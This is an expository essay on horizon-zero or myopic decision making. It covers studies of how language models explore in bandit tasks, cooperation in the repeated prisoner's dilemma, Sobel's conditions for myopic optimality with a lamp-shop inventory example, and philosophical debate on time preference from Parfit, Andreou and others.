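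Statisticians call this kind of problem a *bandit*, after the slot machine. The agent has the same options, or "arms", at every step, and its choices change nothing except what it knows. If it knew the average reward of each arm, it could pick the best one every time, so the entire loss comes from not knowing these averages.

With random rewards, trying every arm once isn't enough to identify the best one. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm B gives 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0. An agent tries both, then always picks the arm with the higher average so far. If B gives 0 the first time, its average is 0, and the agent never tries it again. The same happens if B gives 1 and then 0, because its average falls to 0.5. These two cases alone have a combined probability of 19%, and in each the agent then gets an average of 0.3 less per step than it would from B. A standard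 algorithm called UCB avoids this by adding a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often.

### How well language models explore

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 steps on bandits with 10 or 20 arms. With 10 arms, the two larger models tried an average of 6.5 and had mostly stopped trying new ones after about ten steps. With 20, the largest models tried only 45% of the arms. The models preferred whichever arm had done best among the few they had tried, much like the agent stuck on arm A.

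Schmied and colleagues judged 87% of these models' written reasoning correct, but even when the reasoning was correct, the models chose the greedy action more than half of the time. Reinforcement learning on the bandit problems made them explore more, though still not optimally.

Such training doesn't always fix the problem. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models that had practised on bandits came closer to the highest possible total reward, but also became more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. Adding randomness doesn't fix it either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that making a model's output more random mostly changed how its behaviour looked and left its underlying strategy the same.

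More capable models can also commit too early. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had models search a branching tree for the highest reward with a limited number of queries. Some branches start with high rewards but hardly improve, while others start low and end high. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward on one such tree, while a simple rule a few lines long reached 94%. With 60 queries, the gap narrowed to 77% against 97%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results, even though JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help an agent that searches optimally.

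Other tests show large differences between models. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents in three simulated worlds with no task except to explore for up to 100 steps, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. LLaMA 3.1 8B found 30.9%, GPT-4.1 found 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%. Training that rewarded only task completion made exploration worse, cutting one small model's share from 28.5% to 18.8%. When Ye and colleagues alternated this training with training that rewarded discovery, the model became better at the tasks too.

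The wording of a problem can matter as much as the model. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on bandits with three arms and measured each model's shortfall on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as a version of UCB. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, relied on the names instead of testing the arms, and its shortfall rose to between 0.79 and 1.00, depending on the story around the bandit. Gemini's rose only to between 0.17 and 0.27.

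*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), the newest of these studies, found that some models repeat tests too often and others too rarely. It simulated a laboratory where an agent has 60 measurements to find a good protein. Each measurement is slightly inaccurate, so the agent has to divide its measurements between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used about 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Opus 4.7 used 75%, two older models more than 90%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. All five ended up with a worse candidate than any of the scripted strategies. On data from one real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the scripts, but the lead was uncertain.

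A preference for immediate reward can't explain these results, because the models were rewarded only for their final choice. Karim and Keon tested other explanations on the three models that repeated candidates too often. Giving these models a summary of earlier readings or a description of how the candidates' quality varied hardly changed their behaviour. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, so they had apparently run out of new ideas worth testing. An agent that explores too little may therefore resemble a horizon-zero agent without sharing its objective.

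### Losing cooperation

When other agents are involved, future rewards can depend on how they respond. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. One player's rewards are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| defect | 5 | 1 |

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a higher immediate reward whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two horizon-zero players who care only about their own rewards therefore defect in every round and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

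If the game repeats without a fixed end, players can make cooperation worthwhile by threatening to retaliate. Suppose one player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Against this strategy, constant cooperation brings 3 per round, or 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and can then get at most 1 per round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

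3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. Cooperation and defection are both worth 6 at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. The threat is credible because once both players have started to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

For a single player facing this strategy, the game is a two-state MDP. The opponent still cooperates in the first state and has started to retaliate in the second. In the first state, defecting gives an immediate reward 2 higher than cooperating, but it moves the game permanently to the second state. The two-action trap has the same structure. A horizon-zero player defects because γ = 0 is below the threshold for cooperating.

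Permanent retaliation is the harshest possible threat, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round and it limits a defector to that. No other threat could therefore make less patient players cooperate in every round. Milder retaliation works only on more patient players. Under *tit for tat*, a player copies the other's previous move, so a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating once. Alternating between defection and cooperation then earns 5 and 0 in turn, worth 5/(1 − γ²), and constant cooperation is worth at least as much only if γ is at least 2/3.

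A different arrangement works with less patience. The players could take turns defecting while the other cooperates, so that each gets 0 and 5 alternately. The player whose turn it is to get 0 could get 1 by defecting, but permanent retaliation would then leave it with 1 per round forever. For that player, keeping to the arrangement is worth 5γ/(1 − γ²) and breaking it is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the arrangement holds if γ is at least 0.25. Each player averages 2.5 per round, which is still far better than 1. Horizon-zero players can't sustain even this arrangement, because they give no weight to the reward in the next round and so won't accept a loss in the present one to get it.

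γ can also stand for the probability of another round, so the threshold of 0.5 means that the players need at least an even chance of meeting again. A known last round undermines the threat. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can reward the other for cooperating in the round before, and by backward induction the same holds for every earlier round.

The horizon-zero player's far-sighted partner loses too. If the partner knows that the horizon-zero player will always defect, it can do no better than defect as well. At γ = 0.9, each gets 10 instead of 30, even though the far-sighted player would willingly have kept an agreement to cooperate.

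Two equally selfish players can behave quite differently if one has γ = 0 and the other γ = 0.9, so an observer who sees only defections might mistake a short horizon for selfishness. A horizon-zero player can also cooperate if it cares enough about its partner's rewards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses this problem in language models that play three games about sharing costs and resources. Its statistical model estimates how much a language model values its own payoff, the payoffs of others, equality and the environment, along with its discount factor and how often it considers only the present step. The statistical model predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning. Estimating preferences and planning together reduces the risk of mistaking a short horizon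 for selfishness.

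## When maximising immediate reward is the best policy

A horizon-zero agent loses future rewards only if its actions influence them. In the traps, bandits and repeated games above, an action changed where the agent could go next, what it knew or how another player would respond. If an agent's actions don't influence future rewards, the action with the highest immediate reward is best for any γ.

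### Actions that do not affect the next state

Suppose the chances of each next state depend on the present state but not on the action, so p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s). The Bellman equation for the best policy is then

v\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) · v\*(s′) ], with the sum over all s′.

The future term no longer contains a, so it adds the same amount to every action's total. The action with the highest total is therefore the one with the highest r(s, a), which π₀ picks.

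The result doesn't depend on discounting. The agent's actions don't affect the probability of reaching each state, and in every state the horizon-zero policy earns at least as much immediate reward as any other policy. Its total reward is therefore at least as high, however the steps are weighted.

A standard example is the *contextual bandit*, a bandit in which every step brings a fresh situation unrelated to the last. Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two headlines. Among visitors on phones, 10% click on headline A and 4% on headline B, while on desktop computers the figures are 3% and 5%. The site should show A on phones and B on desktops, because the next visitor will be the same person whichever headline this one sees. (If the site doesn't know the click rates, it has a reason to explore, since its choices then affect what it knows.)

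Maximising immediate reward is also the best policy when successive situations are related, as long as the agent doesn't influence them. For example, weather tends to persist from one day to the next, but what a kiosk sells today doesn't affect tomorrow's weather. A kiosk that can sell either umbrellas or ice cream should therefore sell whichever earns more today.

In *To RL or not to RL?*, Maggi, Andrews and Koblitz (2024) use this test to decide which problems in mobile phone networks need long-term planning. A base station that divides its transmission power among channels can maximise immediate reward, because the quality of the channels depends on the surroundings. A network that decides whether to accept requests for service has to plan, because accepting one now may leave no room for another later.

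The need for planning is less obvious in some cases. Connecting a phone to the station with the strongest signal can require planning because the switch takes time and the network can't immediately reverse a bad one. Even dividing up power can require planning if operators limit how abruptly the settings may change, as they often do to avoid erratic behaviour. The current setting then restricts the next one, so it becomes part of the state.

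### Actions that do affect it

Maggi and colleagues point out that the horizon-zero policy can also be optimal when actions do affect the next state. For example, the can-collecting robot's choices change its battery level, yet for γ below 0.4 its best policy is the horizon-zero one.

In other problems this is true for every γ, because the action that earns most now also leads to the best state. *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a programme that expands its capacity towards a fixed target and is rewarded for each unit it adds. Suppose the programme has 20 units and a target of 100, and can add up to half its current capacity each year. The table compares adding as much as possible every year with adding only 5 units in the first year and as much as possible after that.

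| Year | Added at full speed | Total so far | Added after a slow start | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 18.8 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 80 | 28.1 | 64.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 15.6 | 80 |

Every unit added now brings an immediate reward and also makes later expansions larger. At the end of each year, the programme that expands at full speed has collected at least as much as a slower one, so discounting can't make the slower programme better. The proof assumes that a programme that is ahead this year can stay level or ahead next year. This assumption would fail if growing too fast provoked a ban on further building.

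The horizon-zero policy can even be optimal when its actions lead to worse states, if the damage is small enough. Any other action starts with a lower immediate reward, so it has to make up the difference later. Suppose the horizon-zero action leads by at least g in immediate reward in every state, and all rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. The values of two states can then differ by at most Rmax/(1 − γ), so no other action can catch up if

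g ≥ γRmax/(1 − γ).

For the robot, g is 1 and Rmax is 3, so the test guarantees that the horizon-zero policy is optimal for γ up to 0.25. The true threshold is 0.4, so the test is conservative.

Maximising immediate reward can be the best policy even when an agent's choices affect what it learns, which gave the agent in the earlier bandit example a reason to explore. One example is a transmitter that uses one of several radio channels at each step. Each channel switches between good and bad regardless of what the transmitter does, and the transmitter learns a channel's condition only by using it. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2008) proves that, for a class of these problems, the transmitter should always use the channel most likely to be good now, whether it discounts future rewards or maximises their average.

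One reason is that the knowledge goes out of date. Let δ be the probability that a good channel is still good at the next step, minus the probability that a bad one has become good. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) considers δ of 0 or more and shows that the value of better knowledge about a channel is at most proportional to

1 + γδ + (γδ)² + …

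With γ = 0.9, this sum is about 3.6 for δ = 0.8 and 1.2 for δ = 0.2. If δ is small enough, the knowledge gained from another channel can't make up for the lower immediate reward. If δ is 0, a channel's next condition is independent of its present one. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes* (2017), which deals with a related tracking problem, lists such processes among the cases where the myopic policy is optimal.

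### Sobel's theorem

Between problems where actions don't affect the future and problems that need full planning, there is a class that the agent can solve by looking exactly one state ahead. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, describes it with three conditions:

- The reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action: r(s, a) = L(s) + K(a).
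- The chances of each next state depend only on the action: p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | a).
- The agent can repeat the best action, as defined below, indefinitely.

The proof consists of moving brackets. Bishop and White (2021), in *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments*, write it out for costs instead of rewards and for a more general model. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and take actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … Its return is

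L(s₀) + K(a₀) + γ[L(s₁) + K(a₁)] + γ²[L(s₂) + K(a₂)] + …

Each state after the first is the result of the action before it, so we can group its reward with that action:

L(s₀) + [K(a₀) + γL(s₁)] + γ[K(a₁) + γL(s₂)] + …

The agent can't change L(s₀). By the second condition, the expected value of each bracket depends only on the action in it:

G(a) = K(a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) · L(s′).

Maximising G is a static problem, since the agent can solve it without working out any later choices. If a\* maximises G, no bracket can exceed G(a\*), and an agent that takes a\* at every step makes every bracket equal to G(a\*). Its expected return is L(s₀) + G(a\*)/(1 − γ), the highest possible.

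G includes γ times the expected L of the next state, which a horizon-zero agent ignores. The agent maximises L(s) + K(a), and since L(s) is already fixed when it chooses, this means maximising K(a). It can therefore choose a different action from an agent that maximises G.

### A shop that sells lamps

Suppose a shop buys lamps for 6 and sells them for 10. Each day 1, 2 or 3 customers want a lamp, with equal probability. Every morning the shop decides how many lamps to stock and buys enough to reach that number. Unsold lamps stay on the shelf overnight, and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere.

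The state s is the number of lamps left from the day before, and the action a is the number on the shelf after the morning's delivery. The shop pays 6(a − s) for the delivery, so its expected reward is

r(s, a) = 6s + [10 × expected sales − 6a].

The first term is L(s), because each lamp left over saves 6 today, and the bracket is K(a). The next state depends only on a and the number of customers, so the second condition holds too. With γ = 0.9, a lamp left over tonight is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

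| Lamps on the shelf | Expected sales | K(a) | Expected left over | G(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | **4.67** | 0.33 | 6.47 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **7.4** |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 6.8 |

A horizon-zero shop stocks 2 lamps, but the best policy is to stock 3. The third lamp costs 6 and has a one-in-three chance of selling today, so it brings in only 3.33 today on average. If it doesn't sell, the shop has one fewer lamp to buy tomorrow, which saves 5.4 after discounting. This adds 5.4 × 2/3 = 3.6 on average, for a total of 6.93, which is more than the lamp's cost. Starting with an empty shelf, a shop that always stocks 3 has an expected return of 7.4/(1 − 0.9) = 74, and one that always stocks 2 has about 64.7.

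The shop doesn't have to look beyond tomorrow, because a leftover lamp only saves it 6 in the morning. The shop refills the shelf to 3 however many lamps are left, so the following days go the same way. It never has more than 2 lamps left, so it can always refill to 3, as the third condition requires.

The horizon-zero choice is also best if γ is below 2/3, because a leftover lamp is then worth too little to justify buying the third. It would be best for every γ if the shop sold newspapers, which are worthless the next day.

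### Two meanings of "myopic"

Sobel calls an optimum "myopic" if it follows from solving a static problem. By this definition, stocking 3 lamps is myopic, even though a horizon-zero shop would stock 2. In operations research, a proof that "the myopic policy is optimal" may therefore be about a policy that takes the next state into account.

The usage is common in work on inventories. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem*, from 1995, describes myopic policies as ordering as if the shop could sell its leftover stock at the full purchase price. *Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products* (Ignall and Veinott, 1969) instead defines a myopic policy as one that minimises the expected cost of the current period alone. Even this definition does not specify whether that cost includes a credit for unsold stock. The lamp shop stocks 3 with the credit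 and 2 without it.

The safest way to tell which sense an author means is to check what the policy maximises. If that is r(s, a) alone, the policy is horizon-zero, but if it also includes a term for the next state, the policy has some foresight.

Sobel's theorem also covers games. If each player's rewards and the transitions meet similar conditions, the players can find an equilibrium by solving a single-round game and repeating its solution. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but patient players may still do better by cooperating, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

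### A correction and some extensions

*A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* (Köchel, 1985) gives a counterexample showing that Sobel's assumptions are slightly too weak in the third condition. It also offers several ways to strengthen them so that a myopic policy is optimal from every initial state.

To see why the initial state matters, suppose an unlicensed worker can do odd jobs for 5 a day, or take a one-day course that pays a grant of 3 and ends with a licence. Licensed workers can do only one job, which pays 10 a day. Here L is 0 in both states, and the next state depends only on the action. The licensed job has the highest G, and a licensed worker can repeat it forever, but an unlicensed worker can't start it.

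If such a worker takes the available action with the highest G, they do odd jobs forever, which is worth 50 at γ = 0.9. Taking the course and then the licensed job is worth 3 + 0.9 × 100 = 93. Bishop and White avoid the problem by assuming that the best static action is available at every step, including the first.

Later work found other problems that reduce to static ones. Sobel (1990), in *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models*, gave new conditions for this reduction and applied them to harvesting farmed fish and to competition between firms that advertise. Sobel and Wei (2010), in *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*, added several classes, including one in which the reward is homogeneous in the state. In the simplest case, doubling the state doubles the reward. They illustrated their results with models of investment and revenue management.

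A firm that decides each year how much of its capital to pay out shows how this can help. Under plan A, it pays out 20% of its capital and the capital stays the same size. Under plan B, it pays out 12% and the capital grows by 5%. A firm with twice the capital gets twice as much from either plan, so the better plan is the same for firms of every size. If a plan pays out a share k each year and multiplies the capital by m, each unit of capital is worth

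k + γmk + γ²m²k + … = k/(1 − γm),

provided that γm is below 1. With γ = 0.9, plan A is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2 per unit of capital and plan B is worth 0.12/0.055 = 2.18. One comparison therefore settles what the firm should do every year. This problem doesn't meet Sobel's original conditions, because next year's capital depends on this year's as well as on the plan. A horizon-zero firm would choose plan A.

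Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, considers agents that maximise their average reward per step. Under Sobel's first two conditions, the best policy is again to repeat one action, and the static problem is the same as before with γ = 1. Kantawala also finds that if the rewards and transition probabilities depart from these conditions by amounts proportional to a small ε, repeating the same action loses at most a constant times ε per step.

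The constant depends on the problem and may be large. Kantawala also assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, which rules out irreversible traps like those described earlier. The result therefore does not cover the cases where short-sighted choices do the most damage.

### Short-sighted policies as bounds

A short-sighted policy that isn't optimal can still narrow the search for an optimal one. Suppose the lamp shop closes for good tonight and can't return unsold lamps. It should stock 2 lamps today, as a horizon-zero shop does, and should have stocked 3 on every earlier day. The best number is always at least the horizon-zero choice, which gives leftover lamps no value, and at most the solution of the static problem, in which each leftover lamp saves a purchase the next day.

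The lower bound holds whenever we can number the actions so that higher-numbered ones have a better expected future. Let a₀ be the horizon-zero action. The agent can ignore every action numbered below a₀, because none has a higher immediate reward or a better expected future than a₀. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) includes a bound of this type for agents that can see their state.

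The upper bound is often close to the best policy. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* compared ordering rules with the exact optimum in 969 problems where demand changed over time. The myopic rule, which values leftover stock at its purchase price, cost an average of 2.75% more than the optimum. It did worse when unsold stock was expensive to get rid of at the end of the season. A rule that also used lower bounds came within 0.02% of the optimum, using about 0.5% of the computation that an exact solution needs.

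Bounds are even more useful when an agent can't observe its state. It then has to plan with *beliefs*, the probabilities it assigns to each possible state. There are infinitely many possible beliefs even with only two states, so calculating the best policy exactly is usually impractical.

In some of these problems, solving a static problem still gives the exact answer. Bishop and White study a shop that learns about the state of the market from demand. Customers who find the shelf empty place an order and wait, so the shop sees the full demand however much it stocks. Its stocking decisions therefore don't affect what it learns, and it can solve a new static problem each time its beliefs change. This also requires that the shop never be left with more stock than its new target. If it stocks 3 lamps and sells 1, for example, the low sales must not lower the target below 2.

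If no static problem gives the best policy, two short-sighted policies may still bound it. In *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs*, Krishnamurthy and Pareek (2015) number the actions and construct one policy that never picks a higher-numbered action than the best policy does, and another that never picks a lower-numbered one. Wherever the two policies pick the same action, that action is the best one. Krishnamurthy and Pareek first adjust the costs in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged, so neither bound is the horizon-zero policy for the original problem.

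The method requires, among other things, that higher actions shift the agent's beliefs towards higher states. Lovejoy had published conditions for a lower bound in 1987, but Krishnamurthy and Pareek show that only trivial problems can satisfy them, and replace them with weaker ones. They then measured the share of all beliefs for which their two policies agree:

| Problem | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
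| Measure now, or wait for a better sensor (3 states, 2 actions) | 95.3% | 84.1% |
| 10 states, 2 actions | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| 8 states, 8 actions | 61.4% | 31.8% |

The policies agree less often as γ rises and the future matters more. To see how much the beliefs where the bounds disagree matter, Krishnamurthy and Pareek simulated an agent that takes the best action where the bounds agree and an arbitrary one elsewhere. In the sensor problem, when the agent started with a belief in the area of agreement, its cost was at most 1.63% above the optimum at any γ they tried. When it started outside that area, the extra cost was at most 16.6% at γ = 0.4 and 3.2% at γ = 0.9. In a version of the ten-state problem with continuous observations, the limit for starting outside the area reached 454% at γ = 0.4, so an agent that starts there may still need a proper planning method.

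## Whether ignoring the future is irrational

A can-collecting robot that waits forever on a low battery gives up cans it could have had. Whether this is irrational depends on whether the waiting comes from a preference or a limitation. If the robot gives no weight to later cans, waiting is the best action under its objective. If its objective is to collect as many cans as possible over its whole life, and it fails to work out that recharging would let it collect more, it falls short by its own standard.

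### Not caring and not knowing

An agent that cares equally about rewards whenever they arrive can still behave as if it discounted later ones. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe such an agent, which can't observe how much a future reward will be worth. It knows the average value μ of rewards of that type, and it can imagine the particular reward, which gives it an estimate equal to the true value u plus a random error. The errors average zero, but their variance grows with t, the time until the reward arrives.

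A sensible agent doesn't take such a noisy guess at face value. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, its best estimate is

μ + D(t) · (guess − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + variance of the error / variance of the true values).

If the variance of the error grows in proportion to t, this becomes D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the ratio of the two variances one period ahead. When μ is 0, the average estimate is D(t) · u, the true value multiplied by a weight that shrinks with delay. With α = 0.1, a reward ten periods away counts for half its value and one ninety periods away for a tenth, even though the agent has no preference for earlier rewards.

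Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving now has a payoff of −2, and hitting the pothole will have a payoff of −4. The average payoff from hitting a pothole is −1, the variance of the true payoffs is 1, and the variance of the error in what she perceives at this distance is 9, so D is 1/10. Her estimate of the payoff from driving on is then, on average, −1 + (−4 + 1)/10 = −1.3. Since this is better than −2, she stays on course and loses 4 instead of 2, but her choice doesn't show that she is indifferent to what happens to her car a few seconds later.

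With μ = 0 and very large errors, D is close to 0. The agent then expects every later reward to be close to 0, so it chooses by immediate reward alone, as a horizon-zero agent would, even though it cares about its entire future.

More data on an agent's choices would not necessarily show whether it gives later rewards no weight or is patient but forecasts them poorly. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits a standard discounting model to the patient agent's choices will recover a discount function, D(t), and mistake it for a preference. Improving the agent's forecasts is a better test, because it makes a patient agent act more patiently but has no effect on an agent that gives later rewards no weight.

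Gabaix and Laibson collect evidence that some apparent impatience comes from poor foresight. Monkeys seem to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. When researchers explained to older American workers how retiring later would increase their Social Security payments, labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. This evidence doesn't show that all apparent impatience comes from poor foresight, and Gabaix and Laibson expect ordinary discounting to exist alongside it.

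The driver's choice turned out badly by her own standard, but it was the best choice given what she could see. We could fault her only if she could have found out more and doing so would have been worthwhile.

### Planning without predicting

Sometimes an agent has good reason not to work out what will happen, even when it easily could. Andreou (2004), in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, defends people who form an intention without asking whether they will carry it out. She sets discounting aside, so her "myopic" planner may care about the future as much as anyone.

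Andreou's planner predicts her own later choices only when her goals require it. Suppose she is considering investing in a bond fund. If the fund charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals within six months, she has to consider whether she will need the money before then. If she can withdraw it freely, predicting this would be wasted effort.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon, you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, you will be sure that you won't drink, and it seems impossible to intend something you are sure you won't do. So a rational agent apparently can't win the money, unless it is rational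 to drink the toxin, as some philosophers argue.

Andreou suggests that a rational agent could win the money by never asking whether she will drink the toxin. Intending to drink it brings a million dollars and the toxin does little harm, so forming the intention is worthwhile whether or not she carries it out. Since predicting whether she will drink would not change that decision, she makes no prediction, and nothing prevents her from forming the intention.

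One objection is that intending to do something already involves believing that you will. Andreou answers with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he is absent-minded and may well forget. Another objection is that the facts that make the intention attractive also show that the agent won't drink. Andreou replies that the agent can see the benefit from the size of the prize and the mildness of the illness, but to predict whether she will drink, she would also have to think about herself and her situation tomorrow.

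That further thought would take only a moment, so the intention is fragile. Andreou accepts that an agent who always kept the correct theory of rationality in mind might be unable to form the intention. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, takes the puzzle to show that it is irrational to intend to do something you know will be irrational. Andreou's planner doesn't break this rule, because she hasn't worked out that drinking would be irrational. She would break it if someone's question about tomorrow afternoon made her realise this and she still kept her intention.

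Her everyday examples are more convincing. She often decides to watch one television programme before bed without predicting whether she will stop after one. If staying up a little late does no harm, she does not need to predict this.

A horizon-zero agent would have no reason to form the intention in the toxin puzzle, because the money doesn't arrive until morning. Andreou's planner does want tomorrow's money, but she skips a calculation that wouldn't change her decision. An agent that knows its actions don't affect the next state can skip planning for the same reason. Failing to work out the future is a mistake by the agent's own standard only when the answer could have changed its choice and was worth the effort.

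### An argument for counting later rewards

An agent that gives later rewards no weight may have calculated everything correctly. A critic therefore has to argue that it *should* give them weight, and the usual argument has three premises:

- *Influence:* what the agent does now affects its later rewards.
- *Ownership:* those later rewards will be the agent's own.
- *Timing:* the date of a reward does not by itself change how much the reward matters.

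Suppose an agent's actions affect its later rewards, those rewards will be its own, and a reward's timing doesn't change how much it matters. If the agent has reason to care about its present reward, it then has equal reason to care about its later ones, and should consider them when it acts. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the decision problem. It fails for a kiosk whose future sales depend only on the weather, which its present sales don't affect. The other two assumptions are philosophical claims, and philosophers have denied both.

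The timing premise is known as *temporal neutrality*. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The words "as such" limit the claim to timing itself. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, points out that a neutral agent can still give less weight to a reward it may not live to receive, save money for a time when it will get more out of it, or prefer a life that improves to one that declines, if the improvement makes the whole life better. A discount factor that represents the chance of surviving to the next step is therefore compatible with neutrality, but it can be 0 only if the agent is sure there is no next step.

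A critic of horizon-zero agents needs to show only that later rewards matter at all, which is enough to make γ = 0 wrong. Full neutrality goes further and requires the agent to give equal weight to rewards at every date. An objection to neutrality may therefore justify some discounting without justifying a horizon of zero.

### Does the date matter?

The Cyrenaics, a Greek school of the fourth century BC, came close to defending a horizon of zero. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, they taught that the goal of life is the particular pleasure. They understood happiness as the sum of past, present and future pleasures, and thought it worth having only for the sake of those pleasures. In reinforcement learning terms, they saw no value in the return beyond the individual rewards in it.

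Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, defends a milder character, Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret this attitude. Offered a mild pain soon or a much worse one later, he often chooses the worse one. His critic is a self-interest theorist, who thinks each person should do whatever is best for themselves over their whole life.

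The obvious objection to Proximus is that a pain doesn't hurt less because it is further in the future. Parfit thinks this is the best objection, but that the self-interest theorist can't use it. A pain doesn't hurt less because it is someone else's either, yet the theorist gives special weight to his own. If it can matter *who* feels a pain, the theorist has to explain why it can't also matter *when*.

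Parfit also argues that most of us already think it matters when pain happens. In his example, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or you will have one hour of it this afternoon. Most people would hope for the ten hours, although their life would then contain more pain. Our inability to change the past does not seem to explain this preference, because a prisoner who can do nothing to prevent this afternoon's torture still dreads it, and is relieved when it is over.

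This example is a problem for strict neutrality, but it doesn't support the horizon-zero agent's indifference to the future. The patient hopes that the surgery is over because she cares about what happens to her this afternoon. A horizon-zero patient who isn't in pain now wouldn't care which answer the nurse gave.

Parfit finds it hard to believe that people in agony are irrational to care more about that agony while it lasts, which seems to favour the present over every other time. But he adds that pain matters because of what it is like when it is present, and that we care about future pains because they *will be* present. That is a good reason to reject a horizon of zero. Whatever makes this step's reward important to the agent will be just as true of the next step's reward when it comes, and the agent will then agree. The agent can still insist, without contradicting itself, that only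 what is present *now* counts, but it has no explanation of why its next reward should be worth nothing until it arrives.

In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) tests whether a time bias needs an explanation, using the example of Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than one with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels no different on Mondays. The natural objection is that his preference is arbitrary, because the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer one pain to another.

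David Hume's followers can reply that basic preferences don't need reasons. On their view, preferences may be irrational if they rest on false beliefs or contradict one another, but Garfield's do neither. Others accept that there can be reasons for preferences but still allow people to have them without reasons. Podgorski concludes that the complaint, like the one against people who favour the near future, works only for those who reject all such views. A reader who can't believe that Garfield is rational may take this as a reason to reject the views that excuse him.

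Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, argues that favouring the near future is irrational, because people who do so choose a life that they themselves expect to be worse, merely because of when things happen in it. Greene thinks that if any preference is open to criticism, this one is.

The philosopher Craig Callender objects that nobody prefers a reward *only* because it is sooner, since delay always brings other changes, such as ageing. Greene also answers this objection, replying that nearness can be a bad reason even if it is never anyone's only reason. Similarly, a higher risk of food poisoning is a bad reason to choose a fish and chip shop, even if the shop is also cheap.

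The objection that people who neglect their future choose a worse life is weaker against a horizon-zero agent. Comparing two lives requires combining rewards from different times, and a horizon-zero agent doesn't accept the result as a reason to act.

### Is the later self the same agent?

Sidgwick noticed a difficulty for anyone who cares only about their own good. If they ask why they should give up their own happiness for someone else's, they might equally ask why they should give up a present pleasure for a later one, or care more about their own future feelings than about other people's. Parfit developed this challenge in *Reasons and Persons*, partly by asking what connects a person to their later self.

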